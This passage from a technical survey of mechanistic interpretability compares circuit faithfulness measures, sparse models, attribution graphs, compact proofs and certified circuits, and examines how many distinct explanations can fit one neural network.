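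The model with ordinary training has the smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness but by far the larger one at 95%. Elimadi counts only subgraphs with at least 85% faithfulness as circuits, which excludes the 70% comparison where the order is reversed. But no property of the network determines the 85% threshold. If swapping the names exactly reverses the model's preference, 85% faithfulness corresponds to only 70% of the original logit difference.

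For the ordinary model, raising the target from 85% to 95% increases the circuit from 3% of all connections to 49%, which is too many for a short description. The counts are coarse because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, and a better ranking might find smaller circuits. The advantage of adversarial training at high targets also held for the other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and for a second body of training text.

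The adversarially trained model also had 26% fewer active sparse-autoencoder features on the task (1,196 instead of 1,612). But its circuit was no smaller at targets up to 85%, so fewer active features do not reliably mean a smaller circuit.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Some researchers instead train models to have smaller circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero. On average, the circuits for their test tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

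Researchers can make these circuits as accurate as they want by adding connections, so the share of behaviour the circuits account for depends on their size. The same trade-off between size and accuracy exists in GPT-2 small, but the circuits here start out much smaller.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 feed-forward units in each layer but lets only the eight most active ones through for each token. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. The researchers ranked units by their effect on that probability and added them to a circuit until it met two targets:

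$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}.$$

$P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability when every unit outside the circuit is set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability when the units in the circuit are set to zero. A circuit of eleven units gave $F = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$. These units respond to words in the prompt, to a character being hungry, and to verbs that might come next. Without them, the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 0.2, so other units can partly produce this prediction.

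For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 units reached $F = 0.95$, and the median size was 12. Setting units to zero disrupts this model less than it disrupts GPT-2, because nearly all of this model's units are already zero on any given token.

These numbers are impressive, but they are for one prediction at a time. The search was also designed to stop at 0.95, so that value is not an independent measure of success. The test ablates only feed-forward units and leaves all the attention heads in place. Korznikov and colleagues call $C$ completeness, but it tests only the removal of the whole circuit, which is just one of the deletions that Wang and colleagues' criterion requires.

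A circuit found in a specially trained model does not describe an ordinary model. OpenAI's researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with a more readable copy called a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features. They built transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

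The copies were far from exact, with an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the features entirely replaced the research model's feed-forward blocks, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or highly confident, so the rate on all text could differ.

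To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct and, like Golden, freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The corrected copy then matches the model's output exactly. The attribution graph shows how the copy's active features influence one another and the output, and it includes each correction as an error node. Error nodes have no inputs or interpretation, so a path traced back to one stops there.

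One measure of how much the features explain is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. In one example graph, this share was 0.61, and a more lenient score that gives partial credit was 0.80. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

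Even the explained part is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a partial-credit score of 0.87. Their default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced them to 27 nodes and 0.58.

Although the copy matches the model on one prompt, it may not work the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

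Freezing the attention weights also removes part of the explanation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model wrote "B" because "B" labelled the correct option. The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

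### Which errors a larger circuit repairs

Adding parts to a circuit fixes errors caused by leaving them out, and a circuit that contains the whole network is exact, but the error may not shrink at every step. In Qwen3-4B, going from 79 heads to 189 turned a shortfall of 0.28 nats on symbol labels into an excess of 0.89 nats, because the larger circuit still lacked many of the heads that suppress the answer. A researcher who adds only parts that help with the task will keep leaving out the ones that suppress the answer.

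Backup parts are harder to include because they may do little until another part fails. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They found the eight backup heads by repeating the search after this ablation. Adding those heads improved completeness in the simpler tests, but the worst-case gaps remained large. A description of how the model handles an ordinary sentence may not need the backup heads, but anyone predicting the effect of an edit needs to know about them.

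Adding more features to an attribution graph cannot remove reconstruction errors, because the missing part of the activation does not belong to any feature in the dictionary. Training a larger dictionary reduces the error, but it did not make Ameisen and colleagues' copies respond to changes more like the model. With larger dictionaries, the copies matched the directions of the effects slightly less accurately and their sizes much less accurately. The features also became narrower. Haiku completed twelve test prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues had to group related features by hand, which probably loses information.

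Loose labels are a bigger problem in larger circuits, which have more parts to label. Of the eight "backup name movers", for example, only four closely resemble the name movers they replace, and one seems to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong name. Ameisen and colleagues found similar problems with features for addition, whose behaviour they could check on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature was for any sum that ends in 5, but it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A label that is right for one task can also be wrong for another, because the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out.

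Faithfulness scores do not detect imprecise labels, because an ablation test runs the parts with their actual weights, whatever the researcher has called them. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit therefore applies to 26 heads and the surrounding feed-forward blocks, not to the rule "find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left". That rule gives the right name on every sentence in the task, so it differs from GPT-2 small on the 0.7% of sentences where the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong name.

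## Can a description be short and still carry a guarantee?

A faithfulness score is measured on sample prompts, so it does not show how a circuit behaves on other inputs. A proof can bound the error of an approximate description on those inputs too, as it did for the disturbed tent network. A reader can then rely on the description wherever an error of that size does not matter. Several groups have tried to prove such bounds for trained networks.

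### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no feed-forward block and 8,320 weights. On average, the models gave the right answer on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

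The explanation of how the models do this is short. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to.

A compact proof turns this explanation into a program that computes a number from a model's weights. A separate mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this number is never greater than the model's true accuracy, so running the program on a model proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short and the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does. In this task, accuracy is also how often the model's output matches the rule "output the largest number", so the bound is a guaranteed minimum for how often that rule predicts what the model does.

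The simplest program runs the model on every input. It returns the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the model works, but it takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. A shorter computation has to skip most of the inputs and rely on facts about the model instead. It must give each unexplained part the possible value that would lower the accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

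The first reduction in work comes from how the head combines numbers. Before the softmax divides by its total, the right answer's lead over any wrong answer is a sum with one term for each position. Apart from small effects of position, the sum for (50, 7, 23, 12) is the average of the sums for (50, 7, 7, 12) and (50, 23, 23, 12). If the lead is positive for both of those inputs, it must also be positive for the original. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it allows for position by assuming the worst order.

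Going through every combination of three numbers is still slow, but the program can avoid this by using more of the explanation. Attention hardly depends on the last number in the list and rises steadily with the size of the number attended to, so the program can group all numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst member of the group each time. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

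| How the program checks the model | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Two at a time, with a simplified attention matrix | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the simplification error | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

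The second program does about four million times less work than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. Further reductions in work are small and come with large losses. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off between short proofs and tight bounds across them.

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. A proof that runs the model on every input assumes no structure, so it leaves one parameter for each of the 64 output scores on each of the $2^{24}$ inputs. Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter, which is the paper's evidence that understanding a model helps to shorten proofs about it.

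Even the best strategies leave between about 4,000 and 8,000 dimensions unexplained, which is close to the number of weights in the model. The program still needs the weights, and the sentence about attending and copying only lets it skip some of the calculations with them.

### Why the bounds are loose

A loose bound can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the proof is wasteful. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number $y$, which is 0 or 1. The first term is $10y$, and the second is $-10y$ plus something between −1 and 1, so the lead is never below −1. A program that finds the worst case of each term separately takes $y = 0$ in the first and $y = 1$ in the second, and returns −11. If it first moves the average of the second term, $-10y$, into the first, the two cancel and it returns −1. This trick raises the certified accuracy of the two-at-a-time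 proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, although the explanation of the model is the same.

Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations tended to give tighter bounds. Some of their proofs treat the attention matrix as if it had only one important direction, the size of the number attended to. This approximation fits some of the 151 models better than others, and proofs of the same type gave tighter bounds for the models it fit better. The relationship was loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.41 for the type of proof where it was clearest.

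Noise is harder to handle. Each trained matrix is close to a simple one, and the leftover errors are small and have no apparent pattern. When the program multiplies several matrices, these errors mostly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without justifying it. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor of the attention matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless.

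They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that would make the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up. If so, bounds will be worse in deeper networks, where errors might accumulate over more steps. The models here have only one layer.

### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

The models that find the largest number have no ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLU units. The model adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, so its answer is $a + b$, minus 59 if the sum is 59 or more. For example, 40 and 30 give 11.

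Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as angles. The model studied by Yip and colleagues uses four frequencies. At a frequency $k$, it represents $a$ by $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$, and does the same for $b$. Averaging the two gives

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos s,\ \sin s\right), \qquad s = \tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}.$$

The ReLU layer then has to double the angle from $s$ to $k(a+b)$. With the doubled angle, the model can score each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Earlier work had run the layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but had not explained how.

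Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the weights. Nearly every unit works at one main frequency and has its own phase $\phi_i$, which is an angle that shifts its input. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly $2\phi_i$. The phases are also spread roughly evenly around the circle. For one frequency, and leaving aside a factor that is the same for every unit, the layer therefore computes a sum that approximates an integral:

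$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi_i)]\cos(kc+2\phi_i) \;\approx\; \int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

Each unit adds one rectangle of width $w_i$ under the curve. Students learn the same method for estimating an area by hand.

On any input, the units that are on at a given frequency are those whose phases lie in one half of the circle. As $a+b$ changes, this half-circle rotates, and units switch off at one end and on at the other. A partition description needs a new entry with a new affine map after each switch, but the integral covers all these cases with one formula.

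The formula is approximate, but calculus bounds its error. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width $w$ with its sample point at the centre has an error of at most $w^2/2$. A hundred equal rectangles around the circle would have a total error of at most about 0.2, and two hundred would halve that bound. The real rectangles have unequal widths and off-centre sample points, so the actual calculation is longer. It uses only the phases and weights, not $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one pass over the units covers all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ inputs.

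For the four frequencies, the proved error bound is between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral. Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that the true error is between 3% and 5%, so the bound is at least ten times too large. They say this is because they do not fully understand how errors at neighbouring rectangles cancel, which is a milder form of the noise problem in the earlier proofs.

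They then trained more models, for a total of 151. In 100 of these, the input and output frequencies matched for every unit counted. Among those 100 models, the true error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The median bound for those frequencies was 40%, compared with 85% from a naive calculation.

The bound covers less than an accuracy guarantee would. It covers only the error from the rectangles and from the slight mismatch between phases, for a layer in which every unit has a single frequency. Real units also respond weakly to a second frequency, usually twice the first. The explanation based on main frequencies predicts that the model's scores shrink when $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero, but a formula with that factor fits the scores less well than one without it ($R^2$ of 0.86 against 0.98). The second frequency supplies extra evidence for the right answer in just those cases.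 The bound alone would not have revealed that the explanation was missing this part of the mechanism.

### Circuits that hold over a whole range

The proofs discussed so far started from an explanation that researchers had worked out by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates the search for circuits in image classifiers and certifies each circuit it finds. Its method gives two kinds of guarantee.

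The first covers the inputs. Let $f_G$ be the network and $f_C$ the circuit, with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero. Around each sample image, take every image that differs from it by no more than a set amount. The circuit passes if

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every image $z$ in that range, where $\delta$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second guarantee covers the ablation values. It keeps the sample image fixed and lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that they could take together while the network processes some image in a given range. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the network's for all of them. This addresses the complaint that an ablation score depends on an arbitrary choice of replacement.

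Because no one can test infinitely many images one by one, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then pass it to a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs. For ReLU networks, a verifier can in principle compute these limits exactly, because both the network and the circuit are affine on each region. In practice, it saves time by using limits that are always valid but sometimes looser than necessary. A program can thus use the region structure to certify a short circuit, even though that structure is unreadable as a list.

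The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still certify the result. The table compares this search with a version that checks only the sample images.

| Data set | Parts in circuit, samples only | Parts in circuit, certified | Samples-only circuits that held over the range | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
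| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The parts are single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three datasets. Every certified circuit holds over its range by construction. For ablation ranges, circuits found with zeros or averages held in only 33% to 63% of cases. The certified search for those ranges took between 176 and 5,409 seconds, while the searches without certificates all took less than half a second on average. The guarantee therefore required much more computing time but added only one to three parts to the circuit.

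A certificate of this kind does not cover a new photograph outside the ranges. The search also returns only a list of filters, with no explanation of what each one does. Someone would still have to assign roles to the filters before the result counted as a circuit description, and the verifier would not check those roles.

### What "smallest" means, and what it costs to find

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network that has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts that each compute one bit. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts return 1. Part A copies $x_2$. Parts B and C both copy $x_1$, parts D and E both return 1 if the two inputs differ, and part F always returns 0. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the output always equals $x_2$. The example in each row of the table is a circuit that gives the right output on every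 input.

| Notion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | A |

Quasi-minimality is a weak requirement, since the full network meets it even though part F does nothing. The circuit made of A, B and C fails if any one part is removed, but still works if B and C are removed together. The circuit made of B and D needs both of its parts, but it computes $x_2$ in a roundabout way that part A makes unnecessary.

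The removal search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never stops it working. Ordinary faithfulness scores do not have this property. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, a larger circuit reproduced the model's margin less accurately than a smaller one. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined certificate has the property if the ablation range includes the input range and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed.

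Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for feedforward networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In one version, the task is to find at most $u$ units that, on their own, give the network's output on a single input. They prove that many versions are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network, and that some are harder still. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers, and for approximate answers under several standard definitions of approximation.

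A quasi-minimal circuit is quick to find. If we remove a network's parts one at a time, in any order, some removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network works and the empty one does not. A binary search finds such a removal in about ten checks for a network with a thousand parts. The circuit just before that removal contains one part known to be essential and an unknown number of useless ones.

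These are worst-case results, like the earlier ones about counting regions. Adolfi and colleagues think they are relevant in practice, because existing search methods often return different circuits, or circuits that do not match the model. But the results concern the difficulty of finding the smallest circuit, and they do not rule out certifying a reasonably small one.

Hadad and colleagues also compute a lower limit on the size of any working circuit, which shows how far a given circuit could be from the smallest. They look for small groups of parts such that any circuit missing the whole group fails. Every working circuit must then contain at least one part from each group, so the limit is the fewest parts that include one from every group found so far. In some runs, the removal search had already found a circuit of this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed the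 same test.

### Certifying the search instead of the circuit

A circuit is also open to doubt because replacing a few of the prompts researchers used to find it with equivalent ones can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a guarantee against this that works with any existing search method.

Their procedure makes 1,000 random copies of the example set, each with many examples deleted, and runs the search on every copy. A part joins the certified circuit if it appears in more than a set share $\tau$ of the results. The procedure leaves out parts that fall short of this share. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each example, the guarantee covers up to

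$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements in the example set, with 99.9% confidence.

The formula holds because the random deletions remove all $r$ changed examples with probability $p^r$, and in those cases the change has no effect. A part's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. A share that started above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p^r$ is at least $1.5-\tau$. In the image experiments, $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95, which gives $r = 1$. With larger example sets and more deletion, $r$ can reach 59.

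The paper's theorem states that a part's status will not change at all, but this argument doesn't prove that much. Suppose a search method always selects a certain part unless one particular example is present. Adding that example lowers the part's share from 100% to 60%. The part keeps its majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so repeating the procedure would leave it out. The guarantee holds if we read it as a statement about the majority vote.

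Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task, a harder version of it, and a task where the model must give a number greater than an earlier one. The certified circuits had 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges (connections between parts) than circuits from the same search without certification. Both kinds of circuit gave the right answer on every test prompt from the original distribution. The researchers tuned the settings for each task and reported the best result, so a first attempt on a new task might remove fewer edges.

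They measured this accuracy but did not certify it. It is also easier for a circuit to give the right answer than to match the model's scores, and circuits in GPT-2 Small grow quickly as the target becomes stricter. The indirect-object circuit still contains 12.9% of the model's edges, which would be about 4,200 edges in the graph Elimadi used for the same model.

The image results show more clearly that a stable circuit need not be a faithful one. For each class, such as crocodiles, Anani and colleagues found a circuit and tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits may be good at detecting their classes, but they describe the network poorly, because it usually fails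 on the same images.

### How far the guarantees reach

The guarantees cover different things, and the largest networks have the weakest kind.

| Work | Networks | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformers with 8,320 weights | Accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Yip and colleagues | One-layer transformers with 512 ReLU units | Error of a simplified ReLU layer over all 3,481 inputs |
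| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Gap between circuit and network, near sample images or over a range of ablation values |
| Anani and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and standard image classifiers | Which parts a search selects when the examples change |

None of these papers gives a guarantee for a frontier language model. Anani and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on them. Even if it does extend, it would certify that the search is stable, not that the circuit matches the model. Hadad and colleagues' method depends on verifiers, which they describe as still limited for state-of-the-art models.

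To work on large models, compact proofs would have to overcome three problems. Checking numbers two at a time means 4,096 pairs in the toy task, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion pairs. Large models also have many layers, with feed-forward blocks and normalisation, so small errors can build up in many more places in the worst case. Finally, a proof needs a precise statement of what the model should do, such as "output the largest number", and nobody has one for giving a good answer to an ordinary question.

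Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of unexplained errors instead of bounding the worst case. For a thousand random errors of size 0.01, the estimated total would be about 0.3 instead of the worst-case 10. This approach could give useful figures for much larger models, but it would assume that the errors are unrelated, which might not hold for some inputs.

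## Can faithfulness decide between the two kinds of description?

Ablation scores and proofs both measure how closely a description matches a network, but the closest match is not always the best description. If we compare only outputs, the weights, the full list of regions and a table of the output for every possible input all have zero error, yet none of them is readable. For images of 784 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the table would have about $10^{1888}$ rows.

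Behavioural faithfulness cannot rank these three, and it puts all of them above any circuit that is even slightly wrong. By this standard, a table of GPT-2 small's output for every possible prompt is a better description than the indirect-object circuit, which keeps only 87% of the model's logit difference.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that any single output can always be explained perfectly by tracing every step the network carries out on that input. Such a trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They add that these traces are typically not good explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

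### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful over a dataset to the extent that the activations $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ closely match the network's own activations $x_i$.

Two small networks show what this changes. One is the network from the start of this report, and the other has an extra constant in its second unit:

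$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

$$g = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + 1) - 1.$$

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the second unit of $g$ never receives a negative number, and both networks return $|x_1 - x_2|$. Each unit of $f$ measures the gap in one direction, whereas the second unit of $g$ supplies $x_2 - x_1$ on every input and the first unit corrects the sign when $x_1$ is larger. Setting units to zero on the input (0.8, 0.3) shows this difference.

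| Unit set to zero | Output of $f$ | Output of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 |

Both networks have the same list of regions, with the same input-output formula for each region, so nobody could use that list to predict these results. Their activation patterns differ, however. Where $x_1$ is larger, only the first unit of $f$ is on, but both units of $g$ are.

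Partition descriptions can therefore vary in how much they include about the inside of a network. The fuller version gives the map that each layer applies under each activation pattern. These maps include the weights of any unit that is ever on, usually many times, so this version contains practically the whole network.

| Description of a ReLU network | Outputs | Internal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Table of outputs | Exact | Missing |
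| Regions with one formula each | Exact | Missing |
| Activation patterns with layer-by-layer maps | Exact | Exact |
| Weights | Exact | Exact |
| Circuit | Usually approximate | Approximate, for the parts it covers |

Explanatory faithfulness separates descriptions that behavioural faithfulness cannot tell apart. It excludes the table of outputs and the plain list of formulas as accounts of how the network works, but the weights and an even longer list still get a perfect score.

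The definition also gives odd results for units that don't affect the output. Suppose we add a third unit to $f$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})$, with an outgoing weight of zero. This doubles the number of activation patterns from two to four, and an explanation that omits the unit no longer matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly fix this by counting activations as representing something only if the network uses them.

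Comparing an explanation with a network layer by layer creates a second difficulty. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, note that a network can spread one computation over several layers or perform several steps in one layer. An explanation that correctly treats two layers as a single step contains nothing that corresponds to the activations between them. They propose comparing functional parts instead, wherever those parts lie.

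### Many explanations of one small network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to recover. They think it would be close to a miracle for an explanation to be wrong if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and those activations respond to interventions as representations should.

This argument is only as strong as the tests an explanation has to pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the tests researchers commonly use. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take and return zeros and ones, and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

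A hand-built XOR network shows how several explanations can pass. It has four hidden units, with inputs $a$ and $b$:

| Unit | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $u_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output, $u_1+u_2+u_3-2u_4$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

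We read any output above ½ as a 1. The units $u_1$ and $u_2$ give the right answer on their own, and their algorithm is "one input is on and the other is off, either way round". The units $u_3$ and $u_4$ also give the right answer on their own, but their algorithm is "at least one input is on, but not both". Both circuits have zero error, although each leaves out half of what the network does.

The roles of the units are ambiguous too. $u_3$ computes OR if we treat every value above 0 as "true", and AND if we treat only values above 1 as "true". Both labels are consistent with the output of the four-unit circuit, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ already determine it. $u_3$ counts how many inputs are on, so some of this ambiguity comes from insisting on Boolean labels.

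Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for every way of assigning logic gates to the circuit's units that fitted the activations at each step. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. This is an undercount because they did not consider gates spread over several units.

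They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other. The algorithm passes on that pair if the output changes as it predicts. Two candidate algorithms for XOR passed on every pair, with 159 successful placements in total.

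Many of these explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the same network or put the same algorithm in different places. When Méloux and colleagues widened both hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

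Stricter tests would exclude some of these explanations. In the hand-built network, deleting $u_1$ makes the circuit of $u_1$ and $u_2$ give the wrong answer on the input (1, 0), while the whole network still answers correctly, so the circuit fails Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is also stricter than zero error because it requires the right activations. Removing units changes what later units receive, so a circuit may reach the right answer with the wrong activations. Even an explanation that gets every activation right can leave open what to call a unit such as $u_3$.

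### Larger networks

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large network, but we can still find cases where several circuits work. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each one, joined to the untouched earlier layers, gives a circuit for the whole network.

In general, we should expect many different circuits to be about equally faithful to a network's behaviour. Suppose 40 connections each add between 0 and 1 to a score. They have more than a trillion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 40. If we divide that range into a million equal steps, each step contains the totals of over a million subsets on average, so many different circuits must give almost the same score, and the same answer whenever the decision is not close. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*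 (2026) develops a similar argument for language models and proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task behaviour.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with identical functions in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of pretrained language models. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

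Some disagreements between circuits do matter, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Further tests could distinguish between such circuits, which would be impossible if they behaved identically under every intervention.

### Almost any algorithm in any network

Interchange interventions have a deeper problem when an algorithm's variables need not correspond to particular units. A variable might be spread over a whole layer, so researchers train a reversible alignment map that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. This approach belongs to causal abstraction, a framework in which an algorithm describes a network if the two respond alike to corresponding interventions.

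Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm for that task, under a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and each layer must have, for every possible answer, some activations that produce it.

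The last two conditions are the important ones. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify each input from its activations. The map can also send each swap to activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires, as long as every answer has activations that produce it. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does.

The experiments used a version of the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Swapping this variable's value between sentences should change which name the model gives. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models cannot do the task, but the maps still aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment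 was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

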